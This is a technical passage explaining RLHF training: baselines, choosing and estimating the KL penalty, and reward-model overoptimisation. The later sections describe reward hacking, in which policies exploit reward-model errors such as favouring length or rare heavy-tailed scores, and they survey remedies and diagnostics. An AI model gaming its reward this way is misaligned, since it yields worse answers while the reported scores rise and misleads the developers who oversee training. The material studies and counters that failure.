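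When a real value model is off by e on a prompt, the error adds e² to the average squared advantage. By this measure, RLOO has the less noisy baseline when e² exceeds s²/(k − 1). In the four-response example, the scores have a standard deviation s of 0.65, so a value model is worse than a baseline from one other response if it is off by more than 0.65, and worse than a baseline from three if it is off by more than 0.38. An unlearned prompt shift of 10 far exceeds both limits. A developer can estimate e and s for a particular run by sampling several responses to a few hundred prompts and comparing their average scores with the value model's predictions.

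## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference policy

PPO and the pairwise methods compute their updates differently, but in RLHF they usually maximise the same objective. For each prompt, it is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This objective has an exact solution, which shows what a perfect optimiser would produce for any value of β.

### The best policy for a given β

Writing both terms as one sum over responses gives

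J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Since r equals β · log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

This sum would be a KL divergence if the products π_ref · e^(r/β) added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

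and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reference almost always gives the worst one.

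| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 2.92 | 6.55 |

At β = 1, we multiply the reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e³, or 1, 2.72 and 20.1. The products are 0.900, 0.269 and 0.020, and dividing them by their total of 1.189 gives the second row. Halving β squares each factor, which raises C from 2% to 20% the first time and to 96% the second. A high β therefore limits how often the trained model can produce a response that is rare under the reference, even one with a high reward like C.

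β acts as a price, in points of reward per nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Going from the optimum at β = 1 to the one at β = 0.5 adds 0.68 points of reward and 1.09 nats, or 0.62 points per nat. That is worth doing at a price of 0.5 but not at a price of 1.

A prompt shift cancels in the formula for π*, but the scale of the rewards does not. For any two responses,

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

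With a Bradley-Terry reward model, e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by these preference odds. A person would pick C over B 88% of the time, at odds of 7.4 to 1, so C goes from about a hundredth as likely as B under the reference to about a thirteenth as likely under the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 to the tenth power, or about 485 million. This is less extreme than it looks because whole responses have tiny probabilities under the reference. A 75-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³.

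### The optimum as a Bayesian update

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They accept that a reader may need only one good translation or summary, but keeping a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

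The penalty prevents this collapse, and Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

If rewards are never above zero, e^r can be a probability, such as the chance that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. In the example, subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and makes e^r equal to 0.05, 0.135 and 1. Suppose a program draws responses from the reference model and keeps 5% of the As, 13.5% of the Bs and all the Cs. The kept responses are 75.7% A, 22.6% B and 1.7% C, which is the optimum for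 β = 1, so the program reaches it without any training. However, it discards 94% of its draws, and at β = 0.25 it would keep only about one in a thousand.

In this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence, and halving β has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update. The prior also supplies whatever the reward leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a story's continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

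In the Bayesian view, a run can fail because the reward defines a bad target or because training falls short of a good one. Ziegler and colleagues measured this shortfall using a known true reward from a classifier of positive and negative reviews. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from a small reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum for the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A developer therefore can't use the formula for the best policy to determine what policy a particular run will produce.

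Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without a KL term leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so they attribute the success to minimising the divergence. But the same policy is optimal whether the training is described as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or as minimising a divergence.

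They also acknowledge that their view offers little help with choosing β and doesn't yet explain why reward in Anthropic's runs rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Such a curve does arise if the reference's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimum then raises the average score by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s · √(2 · KL). However, this formula compares the optima for different values of β, while Anthropic measured the policy over the course of training.

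### A fixed β or a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and had a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

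If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 steps. The changes are smaller near the target. For example, β rises by 1% at 6.6 nats.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set target KL divergences from the reference policy of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 6 nats is an average of 0.25 per token. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal curve, 6 nats allow the average score to rise by about 3.5 standard deviations, and 10 nats by about 4.5.

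A target distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the controller adjusts β to reach it whether or not that distance is useful. If the policy has little left to gain at 3 nats and is still below the target, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy drifts further away. With a fixed β, the policy can stay at 3 nats, but a reward model with larger scores would push it further from the reference.

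Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so these values can't be copied to a reward model with a different scale. Response length also matters, because the divergence adds up over tokens while the reward model gives one score per response. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 points for a 100-token answer and 5 points for a 10,000-token reasoning chain.

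Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that developers who still use the penalty have largely returned to a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller, and the open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05.

### In the reward or in the loss

A developer also has to decide where the penalty enters the calculation. The original RLHF recipe subtracts it from each token's reward, so it affects the advantages like any other reward. The value model has to predict it, and a penalty late in a response also lowers the advantages of earlier tokens.

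GRPO popularised putting the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of in the reward. Its code adds β times an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiates it directly, which keeps the penalty out of the advantages and PPO's clipping. If clipping removes the gradient from a token's PPO term, a penalty in the reward can no longer act through that term, but a penalty in the loss still contributes its own gradient.

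If the code computed the divergence exactly and differentiated it correctly, both placements would move the policy towards the same optimum. In practice the code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, so the placement can change the objective.

### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators for a sampled token:

- k1 = log(π / π_ref)
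- k2 = ½ · [ log(π / π_ref) ]²
- k3 = π_ref / π − 1 + log(π / π_ref)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, k1 is 0.693, k2 is 0.240 and k3 is 0.5 − 1 + 0.693 = 0.193. If the only other possible token has a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference, the true divergence, which averages over both tokens, is 0.144.

| | After "yes" | After "no" | Average |
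|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

k1 has the right average but swings widely and can be negative, which a true divergence never is. k2 is steadier but biased. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This extra term averages to zero over the policy's samples and cancels much of the noise.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. He concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

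k3 can also be the noisiest of the three, however. If the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the policy has cut it to 0.001, k3 is 493 on the rare occasions when the policy writes "yes". Its standard deviation is then about 70 times that of k1.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token, gives a less noisy estimate. In the example, it gives 0.144 every time. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops an estimator from this principle, which is called Rao-Blackwellisation. It requires both models' full distributions at every position, while k1, k2 and k3 need only the sampled token's probability under each model.

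Rounding causes errors too, mostly at the start of a run, when the policy and the reference are nearly identical. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that the standard formulas subtract numbers that are almost equal, which can wipe out the small difference between them. For example, if log(π/π_ref) is 0.001, k3 should be 0.0000005. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, π_ref/π rounds to 1 and the formula gives 0.001, 2,000 times too large. Amos proposes more accurate formulas but does not test whether they improve training, and the reward's gradient may well outweigh such errors.

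### Why a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The average of an estimate k over the policy's samples is Σ π(y) · k(y), and changing the model's weights affects both factors. It changes how often the policy writes each token, and it changes the estimate for a given token. For k1 and k3, whose averages are correct, the gradient of the divergence is therefore

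∇KL = E[ k · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇k ].

If the penalty k is part of the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, so it contributes only E[k · ∇log π] to the gradient. Putting it in the loss instead contributes only E[∇k], because the code can't differentiate through the random draw.

Suppose again that one weight controls the choice between "yes" and "no", with ∇log π equal to 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". The true gradient of the divergence is 0.275, which is positive, so the penalty lowers the weight and moves the probability of "yes" back from 0.5 towards the reference's 0.25.

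| | Average gradient with the estimate in the reward | Average gradient with the estimate in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

k1 in the loss exerts no pull on average. Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. A developer who adds it to the loss gets noise instead of a penalty, however large β is.

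k2 in the loss gives the right gradient despite its wrong value. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimator that combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. In the loss, this changes the number that the developer can monitor during training, but the update is the same as with k2.

k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The gradients are close in the example (0.250 and 0.275), but the best policies can be far apart. With the two distributions swapped, the optimum is

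π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, this gives 0.300, 0.049 and 0.651 at β = 1. C gets 65% of the probability instead of 1.7%. The swapped divergence is an average over the reference's responses, and the reference almost never writes C, so making C common adds little to the penalty. Most of the penalty comes from making A rarer.

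k3 in the reward can even push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. k3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". The policy already writes "no" too rarely, but "no" gets the larger penalty, so the update makes it rarer still.

Each token in a response also affects how far later tokens depart from the reference policy. A penalty in the reward can account for this, since each token's advantage includes later penalties. The usual loss term treats each token separately, and Tang and Munos prove that even if its gradient is correct for each token, the term gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

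A related error appears when developers reuse a batch. The responses then come from the sampling policy π_old, so the estimate needs to be weighted by π/π_old. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO leaves this weight out. Differentiating the weight along with k3 also recovers the missing part of the token's gradient, bringing the total in the example to 0.025 + 0.250 = 0.275. Their full method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on competition mathematics, but it also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy, so the result doesn't show how much including the weight helped.

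### How the estimators perform in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| | Correct gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
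| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Some runs with k1 in the loss did about as well as runs without a penalty, which is expected because the gradient of k1 is zero on average. Others became unstable, probably because of the added noise.

Both stable options improved the models, but k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher on mathematics than Qwen trained with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the differences were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

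Shah and colleagues also put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. The resulting Qwen model outperformed the one with k3 only in the loss and did about as well as the one with k1 in the reward. This is good evidence that the gradient matters, because the two k3 runs differed only in where the estimator was placed.

The pattern held when the policy was several updates ahead of the one that generated the responses, although none of the four options has an exactly correct gradient in that case. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept training stable in runs that were unstable without a penalty.

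Tang and Munos found a smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems. At equal divergence from the reference, using k3 in the loss produced about the same reward as using a correct gradient. They suggest that the two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. The estimators differed when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

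The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Shah and colleagues compared runs with the same β, but the same β constrains the policy by different amounts under different penalties. In their runs, a lower β generally gave better scores, and k3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), than k1 in the reward did. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a looser constraint. Shah and colleagues examined divergence and entropy but could not explain the gap in performance.

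Neither study tested k2 as a separate estimator on language models, although Tang and Munos's correct token-level gradient is the same as the one k2 gives in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three estimators on diffusion language models, which don't have to write their tokens from left to right, and only k2 trained stably.

Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default, and they list the settings that select it in three popular training libraries. Their experiments used answers that a program could check, so they did not test the estimators with a learned reward model. The recommendation still suits RLHF, because the argument about the gradient doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. OpenAI also used k1 in the reward for its summarisation models and InstructGPT, so a developer who follows the original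 PPO recipe already has the correct penalty.

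## Checking whether a higher reward means a better model

Even with a well-chosen β and a correct estimate of the divergence, a run can end in overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. The reward model's score and the quality of the answers usually rise together early in a run, but later the score often keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several causes of overoptimization, and two matter most here. One is selection, which favors answers whose scores partly reflect lucky errors. Suppose a score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow independent normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Selection of this kind makes gains smaller than they look,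 but it can't make the policy worse.

The other cause is that training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect this to explain most of the decline in quality. The main reason to keep a reference policy in RLHF is to limit this drift.

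### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Tracking quality throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then ran PPO against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and used the gold model to measure the quality of the resulting answers.

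With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where the initial policy scores zero. Gao and colleagues found this formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted best, so it has no deeper derivation. It also can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it gives:

| KL divergence | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
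|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.84 |

The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, at a KL divergence of d² = e³, or about 20. It returns to zero where ln d = a/b = 2.5, at a divergence of e⁵, or about 148. For any a and b, the policy loses its whole gain at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

Larger proxy models had about the same *a* but a smaller *b*. Lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise the gold score there from 1.79 to 3.09. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

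Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed d · (a − b · d). They chose this formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to 10 nats, where n was 60,000. Predicting new results is stronger evidence for the formula than fitting data already collected.

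The design does not capture overoptimisation caused by labellers' mistakes. If labellers prefer answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also give those answers high scores, and its score will keep rising as the policy produces more of them.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods. The formula predicted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. For best-of-n and similar sampling methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls improvement followed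 by decline inevitable for a broad class of these methods, but the 2025 theorem also allows the true reward to fall from the start.

The divergence at which the gold score peaks varies too much to copy from one run to another. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at 27 nats with PPO and 39 with GRPO. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes without a reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimisation at divergences that the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters tolerated.

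Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(K, ln M). With ten times as much data, the gain would then keep growing for only another ln 10, or 2.3, nats of divergence. They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold scores followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, while M and √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). The larger datasets also always had more prompts, so the tests don't show the effect of extra comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. PPO uses much more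 divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 nats doesn't apply to PPO.

There is now also a method based on real human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the start of the curve before any training, as

gain ≈ A · √KL + B · KL.

A depends on the correlation between scores and human ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 and quality is measured in standard deviations, A is 0.71, and a divergence of 0.1 nats should improve quality by about 0.22 before the second term is included. B corrects this estimate when the highest-scoring answers are better or worse than the overall relationship implies, so two reward models with the same correlation can produce different curves. The formula predicted ratings of held-out answers better than the A term alone, but Choi and colleagues checked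 it only up to 0.1 nats, far below the peaks in the gold-model experiments. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence.

Collecting new comparisons during training helps, though less than the original law suggests. Assuming a and b stay constant, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · ln k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

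Some proposed remedies have also performed poorly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and optimises cautiously where they disagree, but this can't correct an error that all the models share. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, two ensemble methods reached peak gold scores of 0.94 and 1.00, below ordinary PPO's 1.20. Three other remedies also peaked below PPO. Wang and colleagues' own method, which minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best policy under any plausible reward, reached 1.43.

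### What the KL penalty can and can't do

Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with several values of β. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It affected the gold score only by making it level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Even if a KL penalty only works like early stopping, it is useful because the policy can settle near the reference without anyone having to choose when to stop training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compared the penalty with a bonus for randomness, which uses no reference policy. Well-tuned runs with the penalty improved and then drifted only slowly, while runs with the bonus were fragile. But on Gao and colleagues' evidence, changing β can't raise the peak of the curve. A higher peak requires a better reward model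 or a different kind of update.

#### Rare but enormous errors

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference raises the average score by more than 10 points, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. Producing responses that score above a million 0.001% of the time raises the average just as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. When these high scores are errors, the policy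 gets a high reward at almost no penalty while its answers are hardly better than the reference's. If the reference's scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The formula for the best policy also fails, because the average of e^(r/β) over the reference's responses is infinite for every β. PPO wouldn't necessarily find such a policy, though, because it learns only from responses it samples and would rarely sample a one-in-a-billion response.

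Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normal, although the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy would rise by 13.35 nats and its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors. Squashing the reward into a fixed range, as *Preference as Reward* does, removes heavy tails.

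Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β far enough makes true quality arbitrarily high. That seems to conflict with the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might make large errors only on mediocre answers. Even if those errors average to zero, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre answers that the model overrates, and a KL penalty doesn't correct this.

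#### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref, so making a rare response common costs surprisingly little. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ π_ref(y | x) · [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 ]².

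For a prompt with two possible responses, the two divergences compare as follows:

| Change in one response's probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.76 | 125 |
| From 0.000001 to 0.5 | 6.21 | 125,000 |

When the response is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is a thousand times larger, but the KL divergence only slightly more than doubles.

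Scores are least reliable for responses that the reference policy rarely writes. The policy's average error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses multiplied by √(1 + 2χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 10 points and makes no other mistakes, and the reference writes that response with probability 0.001. The root-mean-square error is then 0.32. If the policy writes that response half the time, its average error is 5, which matches the limit of 0.32 × 15.8.

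This limit also applies to heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the chi-squared divergence from 50,000 to 50 million.

Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference does. The combined penalty lowers that limit to about 11 times. They tested this by changing DPO's loss and training on summaries. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the win rates were 56.5% for the new method and 55.8% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The new method's win rate fell far less than DPO's, but its best result was only slightly higher.

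Huang and colleagues did not test a chi-squared penalty with PPO, where the ratio for a whole response could be hard to estimate. If each token in a 100-token response is 10% more likely than under the reference policy, the whole response is nearly 14,000 times as likely. A few such responses could dominate a batch.

### Updates that a small error could reverse

Another approach is to find the updates that depend on scores that could easily be wrong. If an advantage has the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how much the reward model would have to change to reverse each advantage's sign.

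Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the response's features h. For response j, with advantage A_j, the smallest change in those weights that brings the advantage to zero has size

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector and the bars stand for length. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

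Suppose ε is 0.15 and two responses are both a distance of 2 from the group's average. For an advantage of 0.6, Δ is 0.3, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the new advantage is 0.3. For an advantage of 0.1, Δ is 0.05, so the multiplier is −2 and the new advantage is −0.2. The method therefore gives some uncertain responses less weight and reverses the updates for others. An advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.29, so at a given distance, the responses with scores closest to the group's average get the strongest reversals. The developer sets ε by choosing what share of the batch to reverse, which was 40% in one set of runs.

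Ono and colleagues trained policies on summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. They used gold models to compare the policies' answers with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, and each row includes the best of three earlier remedies.

| | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Best earlier remedy | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
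| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though it led by only about 2 points or less in two of them. On instructions, Dr.GRPO made both policies worse than they were before reinforcement learning. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest with small reward models and limited preference data, where wrong signs are presumably most common. It added almost no computing time.

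With Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO's gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats. That peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold score, so stopping Dr.GRPO early would not have matched SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed a strong enough KL penalty. The gold score collapsed under both methods with β = 0.001, while SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01. Ono and colleagues did not test SignCert-PO with PPO's value model in these comparisons.

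### How to judge a run

The final reward can't show whether the model's quality peaked earlier in the run. A developer can check this by saving checkpoints throughout training and scoring each one on the same held-out prompts, using both the reward model and a judge that took no part in training. Both scores are then plotted against the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best checkpoint is near the peak of the judge's curve, even if the reward model's score is still rising.

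Methods should be compared at equal KL, since a policy can score higher simply because it has moved further from the reference policy. This works well for different settings of the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on it for different algorithms, because some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting quality. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n looked far more alike. For different algorithms, the gold-versus-proxy curves and the peak gold scores are therefore worth comparing too.

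The judge should not share the reward model's training data, and the developer should not use the judge to tune the run. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate and then reported the same measure, so all their win rates are probably somewhat too high. People should judge the final candidates, because a second model can share the reward model's flaws. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so a result of 53% could be due to chance.

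New human comparisons of the current policy's answers also test the reward model directly. In Ono and colleagues' runs with Dr.GRPO, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped towards 50%, which is no better than chance, as the divergence grew.

Average scores can also hide changes in length and diversity. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Comparing answers of similar length shows how much of a gain comes from length. However, in the 2024 experiments with DPO-style methods, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. To check diversity, a developer can sample 16 answers to each prompt in a fixed set and track how many differ in substance.

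| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score rises, independent judge's score falls | Overoptimisation |
| Judge's score rises, people see no improvement | The judge shares the reward model's flaws, or the developer tuned the run on it |
| Both scores flat, KL near zero | β too high or learning rate too low |
| Both scores flat, KL rising | Noisy updates, or a penalty with the wrong gradient |
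| Answers get longer, no gain at equal length | The reward model favours length |
| Repeated samples become nearly identical | β too low, so the policy collapses onto one kind of answer |
| A few responses with extreme scores account for most of the gain | Large reward errors that the policy has begun to exploit |
| Answers get shorter and less accurate early in the run | Poor predictions from the value model |

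## What the reference policy keeps the trained model from expressing

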